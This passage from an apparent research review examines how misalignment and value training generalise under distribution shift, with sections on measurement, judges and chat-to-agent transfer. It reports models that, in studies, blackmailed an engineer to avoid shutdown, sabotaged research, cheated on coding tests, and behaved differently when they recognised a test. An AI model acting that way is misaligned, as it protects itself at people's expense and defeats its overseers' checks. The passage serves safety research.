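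As the questions moved into the future, accuracy dropped to zero at the first year that the active policy refused, rather than declining gradually. It was also zero a year later, so years were a less useful scale for grading the shift than their natural order suggests.

All three policies refuse questions from 2027, so training could have improved accuracy for that year only by producing a policy the model had never learned. This makes the 2027 result less surprising. No such policy emerged in 500 training steps per stage, but the experiment gives no reason to expect that ordinary models contain policies with cut-off dates.

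Barzdukas and colleagues describe their construction as "deliberately simple and artificial" and offer it as proof that such failures are possible, not as evidence of how often they occur. They connect it to real systems by noting that advanced models can often recognise tests, and that this recognition could serve as a natural label.

#### A less artificial cue

*Conditional misalignment* describes a case in which nobody deliberately taught the model separate policies. The researchers fine-tuned GPT-4o on recipes, of which 20% were fish recipes with a poisonous ingredient and the rest were harmless recipes without fish. The model gave misaligned answers 8.7% of the time when a user was bored on a fishing trip, but never when the user was bored on a road trip.

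Here, changing one word brought the prompt closer to the harmful part of the training data, so the result supports the idea that behaviour depends on distance. But measuring that distance from the average of all the recipes wouldn't be useful, because four fifths of the training data were harmless and the average would mostly represent those recipes. A useful measure would have to start from the fish recipes, and a developer who didn't know about the poison would have no reason to choose them.

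### Right in one context and wrong in another

Harmless training data can cause a similar problem. In *Aligned Data Can Induce Misalignment via Context Confusion*, Bakman, Yaldiz and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned four models from the Llama and Qwen families on answers that were appropriate in context. Some were about choosing farm animals by sex, which is normal in breeding. Others recommended keeping or sharing research data, which helps other scientists check results.

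The models then applied the same behaviour to people. On questions about gender equality, the share of misaligned answers rose from 0.6–3.4% before fine-tuning to 29.2–51.1% afterwards. On questions about privacy, such as what an app should do with its users' data, it rose from 0.2–2.4% to 11.9–31.2%.

The effect was mostly narrow. Models trained on animal breeding gave misaligned answers to questions about gender equality but rarely to the standard questions for emergent misalignment, where no model's rate of misaligned answers exceeded 2%. A developer who ran only a general safety test would probably have missed the effect.

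The test questions were close to the training data in the models' activations, even though many people would put questions about hiring women a long way from questions about breeding cattle. Before fine-tuning, training and test questions were nearly as similar to each other as training questions were to one another. This is partly by design, because the language model that wrote the data made each test question to pair with a training example. But rewording the privacy questions as much as possible reduced the misalignment without removing it, so shared vocabulary doesn't fully explain it.

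Bakman and colleagues also tested whether closeness causes misalignment. During fine-tuning, they subtracted the average activation of the test questions from the activations of the training questions, which made the two less alike. This greatly reduced misalignment in most cases. Some of the reduction could be because the models also learned the training answers slightly less well, with an average loss of 1.32 instead of 0.94.

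Activation distance therefore correctly indicated that the behaviour would carry over. People usually expect good performance when the distance is small, but here the carry-over caused harm. The questions were similar but needed opposite answers, which makes this close to a concept shift.

The remedy also depended on the kind of data. Bakman and colleagues found that adding up to 4,000 general safety examples did not reliably reduce misalignment on privacy, while adding 50 good answers to privacy questions brought it back to the original level. In Askin and colleagues' grid, by contrast, harmless data from almost any cell repaired the model. The timing may explain the difference, since Askin and colleagues added the harmless data after the harmful training, while Bakman and colleagues mixed it in during training. But it may also be easier to undo a general tendency to be harmful than a specific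 habit that is appropriate in some contexts.

### Could a better distance absorb these cases?

Supporters of a single scale can reasonably reply that these results count against poorly chosen distance measures. People sort prompts by subject because that is what they notice. If the model represents a summary of a medical text very differently from medical advice, then changing the task is the larger shift, and the grid of domains and tasks is no evidence against a single scale. Li and colleagues found that the same advice lies much further away when rewritten as code, which fits this reply, as do the activations in Bakman and colleagues' experiment. *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* adds some support, because test questions whose activations overlapped more with the training data also changed more like the training data.

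Even the Alice and Bob experiment fits if we look at what carried over. Reinforcement learning on A questions taught the model to act as Alice, and it did so on B questions too. A distance measure that placed the two sets of questions close together would have correctly predicted this, but not the fall in accuracy to zero, which depends on how Alice answers B questions.

A good distance measure might predict how far a learned change will spread, but not whether it will help. Chen and Xia make the same point for simpler models by separating covariate shift from concept shift. To claim that one method's advantage grows with the size of the shift, a study needs both kinds of information, because a behaviour that spreads further can raise or lower the score.

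Whether one scale is enough even for predicting the spread is a question that Askin and colleagues' grid could settle. Researchers would choose a layer and a distance formula in advance and measure the activation distance between every two cells in the original model. They would then try to explain the harm in cell j after training on cell i with three terms:

harm(i → j) = source(i) + room(j) − b · distance(i, j)

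The first term is how much harm training on cell i causes in general, the second is how much room for harm the prompts in cell j leave, and b is how quickly harm fades with distance. The first two terms allow training on cell i to cause more harm in cell j than training on cell j causes in cell i, which distance alone cannot do. The formula could always be made to fit two cells, but 12 cells give 132 combinations of different training and test cells, which it could fail to fit.

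Researchers could settle this by adding a fourth term for whether the two cells share a task. If the term barely improved predictions for cells left out of the fit, task would matter only as part of the distance, and a single scale would be enough. The kind of shift would matter in its own right if pairs of cells at the same distance still differed depending on whether the task or the domain had changed.

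## Is a wider gap caused by the shift or by a harder test?

The formula proposed for Askin and colleagues' grid includes a term for how much harm is possible in each cell, because some prompts draw harmful answers no matter how far they are from the training data. Accuracy tests need a similar term for difficulty, because harder questions would lower a model's score even if they were close to its training data.

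### Training a reference model on the new data

Suppose a model scores 65% in-distribution and 45% on an OOD test set, so its generalisation gap is 20 points. Researchers then train a second copy of the model in the same way, but on data that match the OOD set. If this target-trained reference scores only 50% on the OOD set, then 15 of the 20 lost points come from the difficulty of the test, and the shift accounts for the other 5:

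65 − 45 = (65 − 50) + (50 − 45)

20 = 15 + 5

*Measuring the Robustness of NLP Models to Domain Shifts* defines the "source drop" as a model's score on the domain it trained on minus its score on a new domain. The "target drop" is the score of a model trained on the new domain minus the first model's score there. The two can have opposite signs. If a model scores 70% on the hard domain it trained on and 85% on an easier one, its source drop is −15 points. If a model trained on the easier domain scores 90% there, the target drop is 5 points.

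A comparison of two methods needs a separate reference for each. Suppose the figures above belong to method A, and method B also scores 65% in-distribution but 52% on the OOD set, where its own reference scores 57%. B's gap is 7 points narrower than A's, but the shift lowers each method's OOD score by 5 points. B's gap is narrower because B is better at the harder questions, whichever data it trains on. If the researchers used A's reference for both methods, B would wrongly look more robust.

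Difficulty often explains most of the source drop. In the same work, which covers more than 14,000 domain shifts, the difference in difficulty between two domains accounted for 75% to 96% of the variation in fine-tuned models' source drops on five of the seven tasks. On question generation, a large T5 model lost only 0.13 points on average when the domain changed. Its worst source drop was 4.26 points and its worst target drop was 1.16, so testing only the pairing with the worst source drop would have greatly exaggerated the problem.

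Both exceptions were sentiment tasks. In one, models judge what reviewers think of particular product features. A large RoBERTa model had a worst source drop of 35 points and a worst target drop of 32 on that task, so difficulty can't explain those losses.

If a study uses every domain in turn as the training set and the test set, difficulty cancels out of the average drop in performance, because models move from hard domains to easy ones as often as the reverse. Most fine-tuning studies move in only one direction, such as from Reddit to news, so difficulty doesn't cancel out. To separate difficulty from shift, they need reference models trained only on data from the new domain. Seegmiller and Preum's reference models for later months didn't meet this requirement, because they shared much of their training data with the models being tested.

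### Splitting a drop into changed inputs and changed answers

A reference can be used to measure how much a shift lowers performance, but not to identify the kind of shift. Cai, Namkoong and Yadlowsky (2023), in *Diagnosing Model Performance Under Distribution Shift*, developed DISDE, a method that splits a performance drop into the part due to changes in the inputs and the part due to changes in the right answers.

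Let P be the training distribution and Q the test distribution. R_P(x) is the model's average error on input x when the right answers follow P, and R_Q(x) is its average error when they follow Q. These can be compared only on inputs that occur in both distributions, so Cai and colleagues define a shared distribution S, which gives the most weight to inputs that are common in both:

s(x) ∝ p(x) · q(x) / (p(x) + q(x))

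Writing E_S for an average over inputs from S, and likewise for P and Q, the increase in error is the sum of three terms:

E_Q[R_Q] − E_P[R_P] = (E_S[R_P] − E_P[R_P]) + (E_S[R_Q] − E_S[R_P]) + (E_Q[R_Q] − E_S[R_Q])

The first term is large when the test set has more of the familiar inputs that the model already found hard. The second is large when the correct answers to the same inputs have changed. The third is large when the model does badly on inputs that were rare or absent in training.

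Here is an example with invented numbers:

| | Short prompts | Long prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Share of training distribution | 80% | 20% |
| Share of test distribution | 20% | 80% |
| Share of shared distribution | 50% | 50% |
| Error with the training domain's answers | 10% | 30% |
| Error with the test domain's answers | 20% | 40% |

The model's error is 14% in-distribution and 36% on the test set. The three terms contribute 6, 10 and 6 points to this 22-point increase. Changed inputs account for 12 points (the first and third terms) and changed answers for 10 (the second).

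With real data, researchers train a classifier to tell training inputs from test inputs, as they do for the proxy A-distance. If the two sets are the same size, researchers weight each training example by the classifier's probability that it came from the test set, and each test example by the probability that it came from the training set. The weighted errors on the two sets estimate E_S[R_P] and E_S[R_Q].

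Cai and colleagues tried this on a model that predicts whether people have jobs. It was 70% accurate in West Virginia, where it was trained, and 61% accurate in Maryland. They had deliberately left out education, which affects employment and differs between the two states. As expected, the second term was large. A new model trained in West Virginia with education included was 70% accurate in Maryland.

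They also examined domain-adversarial training, which makes a model's internal features hard to tell apart across domains. On satellite images, it reduced the part of the drop due to changed features but increased the part due to changed relations between features and labels, and the model was no better overall. This may be why a similar method brought domains closer in the BERT experiments on Amazon reviews without improving accuracy.

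DISDE's third term doesn't separate unfamiliar inputs from hard ones, so researchers testing whether a shift widened a gap still need a reference model trained on the target data. DISDE's estimates are also least reliable for large shifts, because when a classifier can separate the two sets of prompts almost perfectly, the shared distribution is estimated from only a few atypical examples.

Researchers can get more overlap by comparing broad features, such as topic and length, instead of whole prompts. But the effect of anything they leave out may look like a change in the right answers, as the effect of education did. *Omitted Variable Bias in Language Models Under Distribution Shift* (2026) adds that some relevant variables can't be read from the text, and that ignoring them can make estimates of performance after a shift too optimistic.

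An average can also hide which subgroups are affected. *Who experiences large model decay and why?* (2025) describes a test for performance drops within subgroups. The researchers applied it to a small model fine-tuned to detect toxic comments and found evidence that changed inputs had reduced accuracy by more than 5% in a subgroup containing at least 5% of the comments. Comments in that subgroup were more often about politics, society, race and identity.

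### What pretraining already covered

Two test sets can be equally far from the fine-tuning data even though the pretrained model already handles one of them much better. Teterwak, Saito and colleagues (2025) studied this with five image collections in *Is Large-Scale Pretraining the Secret to Good Domain Generalization?* They trained models on some domains, such as sketches and product photos, then had them classify images from another.

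All the models started from a version of CLIP, which learns in pretraining to match images with captions. Before any fine-tuning, the researchers measured the cosine similarity between CLIP's embedding of each test image and its embedding of the correct label. They called images above 0.21 "in-pretraining" and images below it "out-of-pretraining", after discarding those below 0.15, where many labels were wrong. These are some of the average accuracies:

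| Method | In-pretraining | Out-of-pretraining |
|---|---|---|
| CLIP without fine-tuning | 79.0% | 48.1% |
| Standard fine-tuning | 71.1% | 47.0% |
| MIRO (keeps features close to CLIP's) | 81.7% | 52.4% |
| MPA (averages weights during training) | 79.8% | 53.0% |
| CLIPood (keeps weights and outputs close to CLIP's) | 84.7% | 57.1% |
| Reference trained on all domains | 91.0% | 75.8% |

CLIPood was about 6 points behind the reference on in-pretraining images and about 19 behind on the others. The ranking of methods also changed, with MIRO beating MPA on in-pretraining images but losing to it on the others. A much larger reversal occurred on wildlife photos. Compared with a method that trains the final layer first, CLIPood scored 22.6 points higher on in-pretraining images but 3.2 points lower on the rest.

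A method's advantage could therefore appear to change with distance from the fine-tuning data only because the more distant test sets contain fewer examples that the pretrained model already handled well. Comparing against a reference model trained on the target data doesn't remove this confound. The reference model here also started from CLIP, and its score fell by 15 points between the two groups.

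Some of the fall in accuracy is probably because the out-of-pretraining images were harder to classify. They often showed a small object in a busy scene, such as a car in front of historic buildings. The split also reflects how well CLIP had learned to label an image, not whether its pretraining data contained similar images. Similarity to the nearest pretraining image only weakly predicted accuracy after fine-tuning. Searching a language model's pretraining data for near-copies of the test prompts might therefore not be enough to measure the shift, even when the data are public.

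A simpler check is to score the model on every test set before fine-tuning. In the repeat of the Reddit-to-news experiment, Llama already had a 29-point gap at that stage.

### How the score can change the gap

Misalignment rates depend heavily on which questions researchers ask. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* fine-tunes eight models on each of 13 datasets, then tests the resulting 104 models with both the usual eight open-ended questions and EMERGE, a benchmark for emergent misalignment that the paper introduces. EMERGE has 3,202 prompts covering eight behaviours, such as deception and sycophancy.

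The two tests ranked 21% of dataset pairs in opposite orders. Models trained on insecure code had an average misalignment rate of 0.00 on the eight questions, although EMERGE showed an increase in discrimination. Still, the two tests correlated at 0.84 across the 104 models, so the eight-question test is a fair guide to the overall size of the change.

The threshold for calling an answer misaligned also matters. Gupta, Nutter and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, re-scored existing answers. For a model trained on bad legal advice, the misalignment rate was 26.87% if an alignment score of exactly 30 counted as acceptable and 42.00% if it counted as misaligned. For a model trained on unpopular aesthetic tastes, the two rates were 3.72% and 9.62%. The difference between the models was either 23 or 32 percentage points, depending on how a score of 30 was classified, which many papers don't report.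 Averaging over the probabilities the judge gave to each possible score removed this dependence on the threshold. Changing the judge from GPT-4o mini to GPT-5 mini also raised the rate for the aesthetic model from 3.72% to 8.02%.

EMERGE also averages over the judge's probabilities, and its results depended much less on the thresholds. It tested 15 combinations, and the order of the eight models hardly changed. The models' overall scores were also fairly stable, with a standard deviation across the combinations of 3% to 12% of the average for every model except one, whose score was close to zero.

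The measured size of a change also depends on whether researchers report it in raw points or as a share of the largest possible increase. On deception, the misaligned rate rose by 23.7 points for Llama-3.3-70B and by 12.3 points, about half as much, for Gemma-4-31B. But Gemma started at about 70%, so its rise was 0.425 of the maximum possible, almost the same as Llama's 0.446.

A judge may be more accurate on one test set than another. In EMERGE, the two judges' agreement with human labels, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, averaged about 0.6 over the eight behaviours. Their agreement was 0.44 and 0.36 for deception but 1.00 and 0.72 for hostility towards humans. These figures are imprecise because each rests on about 22 answers from a sample that over-represented difficult cases. But if a more distant test set contains more of the prompts that judges misread, the measured gap could widen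 without any change in behaviour.

Fine-tuning can also raise the rate of misaligned answers without harmful training data. The aesthetic model was trained only on harmless preferences, yet 5.88% of its coherent answers counted as misaligned under the averaging method. EMERGE's control models, which were mostly trained on the same prompts as the harmful models but with good answers, showed almost no average change. These results are compatible because the aesthetic data were unusual and the EMERGE control data were ordinary. Control data should probably be as unusual as the harmful data they are compared with.

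### Few test sets and many measures

Three results can come in six orders, so even if a method's advantage had nothing to do with distance, it would increase in the predicted order across three OOD test sets one time in six. The chance is one in two with two OOD sets, as in Kirk and colleagues' instruction-following experiment, and 1 in 120 with five.

Trying several distance measures makes a false result more likely. If 12 measures ordered three test sets independently, at least one would produce the predicted pattern 89% of the time. Real measures are related, so the true figure would be lower, but they are far from interchangeable. *Domain Divergences* gives these correlations between distance and the drop in performance:

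| Measure | Labelling parts of speech | Finding names | Judging sentiment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cosine distance | 0.02 | 0.22 | −0.01 |
| Jensen–Shannon divergence | 0.41 | 0.48 | 0.71 |
| Rényi divergence (a relative of KL) | 0.39 | 0.38 | 0.72 |
| Proxy A-distance | 0.48 | 0.43 | 0.54 |
| Maximum mean discrepancy, one version | 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.61 |

A different measure had the highest correlation on each task, and even the highest of these leaves about half of the variation unexplained. These experiments used DistilBERT, a small, older model. Cosine distance was nearly useless for two of the tasks, although it is popular and worked well when Li and colleagues used activations to predict harmful answers. The same experiments also showed that many examples in one dataset were closer to another dataset than to their own, so a single distance between datasets can hide a lot of overlap.

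Later results agree only partly. *Measuring the Robustness of NLP Models to Domain Shifts* reports 0.43 for Jensen–Shannon divergence on sentiment, compared with the earlier 0.71. In six of its seven tasks, the difference in difficulty between the domains predicted the source drop better than the distance between them did. For question generation, the source drop had a correlation of 0.98 with the difference in difficulty and 0.02 with distance.

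Even measures that agree with each other, like the four in LENS, can fail to predict the losses.

### A protocol for testing a widening claim

Researchers who want to show that method B's advantage over method A grows with the shift could do the following:

1. Choose at least five OOD test sets and rank them before seeing any scores. Publish the ranking rule with all its settings, such as the encoder or layer.
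2. Score the pretrained model on every test set. If its scores fall in the same order as the ranking, choose different sets or match them on this score.
3. Train both methods on the original data with several random seeds. For each method and test set, also train a reference on the same amount of matching data.
4. Use at least two judges and check them against human labels on every test set. State what happens to scores exactly on a threshold, as Gupta and colleagues recommend, and repeat the analysis with other thresholds.
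5. For each test set k, calculate how much less the shift costs B than A:

   advantage(k) = [reference_A(k) − score_A(k)] − [reference_B(k) − score_B(k)]

6. Test whether this advantage rises with the ranking, and whether it does so across seeds. Compare models with similar ID scores, since gaps can change along a single probit line.
7. Repeat the test with a second, different kind of distance, and report both results.

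This requires six main training runs and 30 reference runs for two methods, five test sets and three seeds. Reference runs for RLHF would also be expensive because they need human preferences from each new domain. If B's advantage grows in the ordinary gaps but not in step 5, the further tests are probably just harder in a way that favors B. If the advantage grows in step 5 under one distance but not the other, the claim holds only for that definition of "further".

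## How far value training carries from chat to agentic work

Developers have mostly taught models good values through conversations, but people increasingly use models for agentic work, in which they read files, send emails or run code over many steps. Nearly all of Anthropic's safety training for the Claude 4 models consisted of chats without tools. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) reports that this was enough for chatbots but not for agents. In tests where Claude handled a fictional company's email, it sometimes blackmailed an engineer to avoid being shut down. The researchers concluded that the safety training hadn't covered such situations and that the model therefore fell back on what it had learned in pretraining.

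This is an example of value misgeneralisation, in which a capable model acts in new situations on values its developers did not mean to teach. Several developers have since tested whether better value training carries over. They train a model in one setting and test it in others they consider increasingly different, but none has measured how different those settings are.

### Documents about well-behaved AI

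In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) asked whether models behave badly partly because their training data contain so many descriptions of AI behaving badly. They had Claude Opus 4.5 write 4,174 questions, each giving an AI a choice between an aligned and a misaligned action. For the 2,671 questions based on articles and similar sources, they generated thousands of documents per question, including news reports, lectures and science fiction, in which an AI faces a similar choice. The other 1,503 came from a textbook and had no matching documents.

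They then pretrained models with 6.9 billion parameters, using these documents as about 1% of the data. These are the shares of questions on which the models chose the misaligned action:

| Documents added | Article questions | Textbook questions |
|---|---|---|
| None | 45% | 40% |
| AI acting well | 9% | 6% |
| AI acting badly | 51% | 40% |

The documents about well-behaved AI lowered the rate by 36 points on the article questions and by 34 on the textbook questions, so their effect hardly shrank. The documents about badly behaved AI had a small effect on the article questions and none on the textbook questions.

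OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* (March 2026) tests the same documents on a much more capable model, roughly the size of OpenAI's reasoning model o4-mini. It compares three versions of the model. The "aligned" version trained on 230,000 documents (about 340 million tokens) in which AIs act well, and the "misaligned" version trained on the same number in which they act badly. The baseline skipped this stage, which researchers call midtraining because it comes between pretraining and fine-tuning. All three versions then went through SFT and RL on mathematics, coding and reasoning questions, with no safety training.

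The researchers used three groups of tests, ordered by how far they judged each to be from the documents:

- **Multiple-choice questions:** the article and textbook questions.
- **Chat:** seven tests, including compliance with OpenAI's rules for its models and real ChatGPT conversations chosen because they tend to draw deceptive answers.
- **Agentic work:** tests of covert rule-breaking, and coding problems that a model can pass only by cheating.

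On the multiple-choice questions, the aligned version did best and the misaligned version did worst, with smaller differences on the textbook questions. The aligned and misaligned versions scored similarly on five of the seven chat tests. The aligned version did better on a blackmail test, but the misaligned version did better on a test of concern for human wellbeing. On the agentic tests, the three versions' average scores did not differ significantly.

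Whether the AIs in the documents behaved well or badly therefore affected the multiple-choice results but had almost no effect in chat. The subject of the documents may still have helped in chat, because both midtrained versions did at least as well as the baseline on every chat test and much better on two. OpenAI suggests that both kinds of documents made alignment more salient to the model. This benefit did not appear in the average agentic scores.

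### When a closing gap is bad news

A small generalisation gap is usually a good sign, but the gap that closes in OpenAI's study is a different one. It is the difference between two models on the same test, and it shows how much the value training achieved there:

training effect = trained model's score − baseline's score

If this difference shrinks on more distant tests, the training is losing its effect. Here is an example with invented alignment scores:

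| | Near test | Far test | Generalisation gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained model | 95 | 70 | 25 |
| Baseline | 85 | 70 | 15 |
| Training effect | 10 | 0 | |

The trained model is at least as good as the baseline on both tests, yet its generalisation gap is 10 points wider. This always happens when a positive effect fades, because the difference between the two generalisation gaps equals the training effect on the near test minus the training effect on the far test:

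(95 − 70) − (85 − 70) = (95 − 85) − (70 − 70)

The model without value training has the smaller generalisation gap, so a developer who chose by that measure would pick the wrong model. The two models also converge on the far test, which indicates that value training generalised worse there, not better.

Something other than distance may explain why the effect faded in OpenAI's study. The documents were based on the article questions, so the nearest test is necessarily close to the training data. The later tests differ in subject, format and scoring all at once. RL also improved the models' scores on every chat test except blackmail, and the researchers concluded that RL mattered more than the documents on both the chat and the agentic tests.

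The ordering is also debatable. OpenAI counts its blackmail test as chat, but adapted it from the "agentic misalignment" scenarios, which Anthropic treats as agentic. The aligned version did better than both others on this test, so moving the test to the agentic group would make the effect of the documents look slightly more durable without any change in the models' behaviour.

### Near-copies of the test or advice to users?

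Kutasov and colleagues first tried to fix Claude's blackmail problem by training on scenarios much like the test. The test averaged results across three kinds of scenario, in which the model could blackmail someone, sabotage research or frame someone for a crime. The researchers generated similar scenarios and kept about 10,000 transcripts in which the assistant behaved well. Supervised fine-tuning on these transcripts reduced Claude Sonnet 4's misalignment rate only from 22% to 15%.

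They then improved the answers by giving the model extra instructions while it generated them, such as to oppose deception and be open about uncertainty. They removed these instructions before training. In the new answers, the assistant still refused to do anything unethical, but also explained its ethical reasons. Training on these answers reduced the rate to about 3%.

In a third dataset, a user faces the dilemma instead of the AI, and the AI gives advice. In one example, a security engineer asks whether automated defences for a power grid should have more freedom to act without human approval. The AI discusses how to respond faster while keeping people in charge of important decisions.

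| Training data | Tokens | Misalignment rate |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 22% |
| Near-copies of the test, good behaviour only | 30 million | 15% |
| Near-copies, with ethical reasons | 29 million | about 3% |
| Near-copies, with ethical reasons | 85 million | about 1% |
| Advice to users | 3 million | about 1% |

Training on the advice worked as well on the original test as training on 28 times as much data that resembled the test more closely. The advice also led to a better overall score for misaligned behaviour on a broader automated assessment than either size of the near-copy dataset. By contrast, in Kordi and colleagues' experiments on difficulty, training usually helped most on test questions close to the training data.

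Anthropic's released models show a similar pattern. Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was trained on near-copies of the tests, almost never blackmailed anyone in them. But in situations far from its training, it misbehaved much more often than Claude Opus 4.5, which was not trained on near-copies. The two models also differ in other ways, so this comparison is weaker evidence than the experiment.

#### Far in format, close in subject

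The advice was very different from the test in format but fairly close in subject, so it is not clear that the two were far apart overall. In the advice, the AI had no tools and no goal of its own to protect. But to create the data, the researchers gave a model a summary of the failure that worried them, in which an AI takes extreme action to advance its own interests, and asked for relevant principles. They also chose dilemmas in which users could get what they wanted by breaking norms or avoiding oversight.

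The result here fits Askin and colleagues' finding that harmless data from almost any part of their grid repaired a misaligned model. Their other finding, that harmful behaviour spread less easily when the task changed, might have suggested that moving from giving advice to taking action would be a problem.

The quality of the answers mattered at least as much as the choice of scenario. In the last step of making the advice data, Claude rewrote each answer to fit Anthropic's constitution more closely. Without this step, the misalignment rate was 19% instead of about 1%. The prompts came from the same process in both cases, so any measure that compares only prompts would put both datasets at about the same distance from the test and miss nearly all of the difference in transfer.

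Some of the distance between chat and agentic work may also be superficial. Kutasov and colleagues took ordinary chat environments for RL, left the user's request unchanged, and added more varied system prompts and descriptions of tools that were never useful. Models trained with some of these modified environments improved slightly faster on the agentic tests. Claude Sonnet 4 also misbehaved more often when the AI in a scenario had a name other than Claude.

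Training on documents can also carry over to agents. In another experiment, training on a large set of documents about the constitution, together with stories about admirable AIs, cut the blackmail rate from 65% to 19%, which is still high. The stories weren't about blackmail or the other tested situations, so this is better evidence of broad transfer than the advice result.

### The same fine-tuning data, different values

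Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026), in *Model Spec Midtraining*, changed what a model learned before fine-tuning. They wrote two specifications explaining why an AI prefers some cheeses to others, such as cream cheese to Brie. In one, the AI values affordable things, and in the other it values American culture. They midtrained one copy of Llama 3.1-8B on documents about each specification, then fine-tuned both copies on the same conversations about cheese.

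The first model came to prefer more affordable art, transport and fashion, while the second gave more pro-American political opinions. The cheese conversations and the test questions were the same for both models, so no measure of the distance between the conversations and the questions could have predicted which value each model would adopt. The conversations fit either value, and the earlier documents determined which one the model learned.

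The researchers then used the method on agentic misalignment. They wrote a specification about self-preservation and the danger of thinking that the end justifies the means. They midtrained two Qwen models on documents about the specification, then fine-tuned them on conversations with one user message and one assistant answer. In the tests, the models managed a company's email, read there that they might be replaced, and had an opportunity to do harm to prevent it.

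| Training | Qwen2.5-32B | Qwen3-32B |
|---|---|---|
| No additional training | 68% | 54% |
| Fine-tuning on answers with written reasoning | 48% | 14% |
| Specification documents, then fine-tuning | 5% | 7% |

Training on the conversations alone carried over only partly to agentic work, especially for Qwen2.5, but it worked very well after training on the documents. As with Anthropic's advice data, the training material addressed the failure that the researchers later tested. They also applied the midtraining to models that already had instruction training, according to a comment under the forum copy of *Model Spec Midtraining*, whereas the cheese experiment started from a base model.

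The documents' advantage disappeared on Qwen3 when the researchers used enough fine-tuning examples with written reasoning. A gap also closed in OpenAI's study, but this result has a different meaning because both methods had brought misalignment close to zero, so the test could no longer distinguish them.

#### A partly successful replication

Baines, Bostock and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining*, repeated both experiments. For cheese, they asked whether the documents and the conversations did more together than one would expect from their separate effects:

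interaction = T(both) − T(conversations only) − T(documents only) + T(neither)

Here T is how strongly the model shows the value. A positive interaction means that the documents changed what the model learned from the conversations about cheese. If the documents had only taught the value on their own, the interaction would be zero. Across six models and two values, the interaction was clearly positive in six of the 12 cases, marginal in one and indistinguishable from zero in five. The cheese result therefore holds in some models but is not reliable.

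The agentic result held up better. With the released Qwen2.5 models, the researchers measured misalignment rates of 48% after fine-tuning alone and 3% when training on the documents came first. But in models they trained themselves, replacing 2% of the fine-tuning examples with ones that contradicted the specification raised the rate from 6% to 31%, still below the 65% measured without the documents.

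In their main experiment, Baines and colleagues invented a world in which an AI assigns crews to trading ships. They midtrained a model on documents about a charter of fair rules, then fine-tuned it on examples where following the charter and saving money led to the same choice. When the two conflicted, the model followed the charter 90% of the time. After the researchers changed 2% of the examples to favour saving money, the model followed the charter only 13% of the time.

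In conversation, however, the two models knew the charter about equally well and were about equally likely to say they preferred following rules to making a profit. A developer who tested their values only by asking about them would have missed that one model usually followed the charter and the other usually ignored it.

The researchers also used the charter to test behaviour that the fine-tuning examples never demonstrated. They fine-tuned models on examples covering five of its seven clauses and tested them on the other two. Midtraining on the charter raised compliance with those two clauses from 19% to 53% in one model and from 26% to 37% in another. The gains were smaller when the midtraining documents described the two clauses without showing an AI applying them.

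Fine-tuning can undo some of what midtraining taught. In another experiment, the researchers taught models the rules of an invented programming language, then fine-tuned the models on examples that used half of the rules. The largest model's use of those rules rose from 76% to 91%, but its use of the other rules fell from 75% to 50%. All the rules belonged to the same language, so a reader would probably have judged the shift small.

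### Rewarding good behaviour in one domain

OpenAI's later work used RL instead of documents. In *Reinforcement Learning Towards Broadly and Persistently Beneficial Models*, Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues (2026) wrote descriptions of 15 beneficial traits, such as truthfulness and openness to correction, and had a language model turn them into realistic conversations in 12 domains. They replaced 5% of a standard RL mixture with these conversations and rewarded answers that showed the traits. The baseline used the same amount of compute on the standard mixture alone.

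On new conversations of the same kind, the trained model scored 0.607, about 20 points higher than the baseline's 0.406. On 53 independently made tests, it did better than the baseline on 44, with an average gain of 9.1 points. Thirty of the improvements were statistically significant, and so were three of the declines. The improvements included less deceptive use of tools, although the researchers had not rewarded good behaviour during tool use.

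The tests have different scales and leave different amounts of room for improvement, so the drop from 20 points to 9 may not mean that the effect fades. The researchers didn't order the 53 tests by distance, so it is unclear whether the gains shrank steadily with distance. The average gain was 3.6 points on the 16 tests that used data from real conversations with OpenAI's products, which implies an average of about 11.5 on the other 37. The gain on real data, though much smaller, makes it less likely that the model had merely learned to recognise artificial tests.

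#### From health to coding

For a stricter test, Jagadeesh and colleagues used only conversations about health for the 5%. The resulting model beat the baseline on 17 of 19 tests unrelated to health, and its average gain across all 19 was 11.3 points. On coding problems designed to elicit cheating, its score rose from 0.136 to 0.400 (higher means less cheating). When the researchers instead left out all health and science conversations, the model still improved on health tests.

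Medical conversations and programming differ greatly in subject and also in task, so this is strong evidence that value training can cross a shift that most people would call large. But a truthful answer about a medicine and an honest solution to a coding problem may both depend on the same general tendency to be honest. If so, the tests are far from the training data in subject but near it in the behaviour they require. Jagadeesh and colleagues include this possibility in their hypothesis. Comparing descriptions of the traits probably wouldn't reveal it, since such descriptions were poor predictors of transfer between individual values in Liu and colleagues' experiments.

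As a control, the researchers in the same study trained another model on the same conversations but rewarded general helpfulness instead of the beneficial traits. This model did not improve significantly on any of ten representative tests, while the model rewarded for the traits improved significantly on seven. As with Anthropic's rewritten advice, the transfer was very different even though the prompts were the same.

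Caution explains some of the improvement but not most of it. The trained model refused or partly refused 23.9% of requests in the alignment tests, compared with 13.2% for the baseline. On requests that both models answered, the trained model still did better on 19 of 20 tests.

### Do these findings conflict?

OpenAI's documents about AI made no clear difference to agents overall, while a much smaller amount of advice nearly eliminated misbehaviour in Anthropic's agentic tests. This looks like a contradiction, but the studies differ in many other ways:

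| Study | Value training | Training afterwards | Result on agentic tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's midtraining study | Documents about AIs making choices | SFT and RL on mathematics, coding and reasoning | No significant average difference |
| Kutasov and colleagues | Advice to users, with ethical reasons | None | Misalignment fell from 22% to about 1% |
| Li, Wichers and colleagues | Documents explaining a specification, then chats | None | Misalignment fell from 68% to 5% and from 54% to 7% |
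| Jagadeesh and colleagues | RL on realistic conversations | None, since other RL ran alongside | Deceptive tool use and cheating on code fell |

Differences in later training are one likely reason the results differ. In OpenAI's midtraining study, the RL stage did not reward good values, so it did not reinforce what the model had learned from the documents. Kutasov and colleagues found that the benefits of their constitution documents survived RL, but their RL targeted harmlessness, so it rewarded similar behaviour. Tice and colleagues used SFT and DPO after pretraining, including many safety examples. When prompted to behave well, their model trained on documents about well-behaved AI still chose the misaligned action 9% of the time, compared with 34% for the model trained without those documents.

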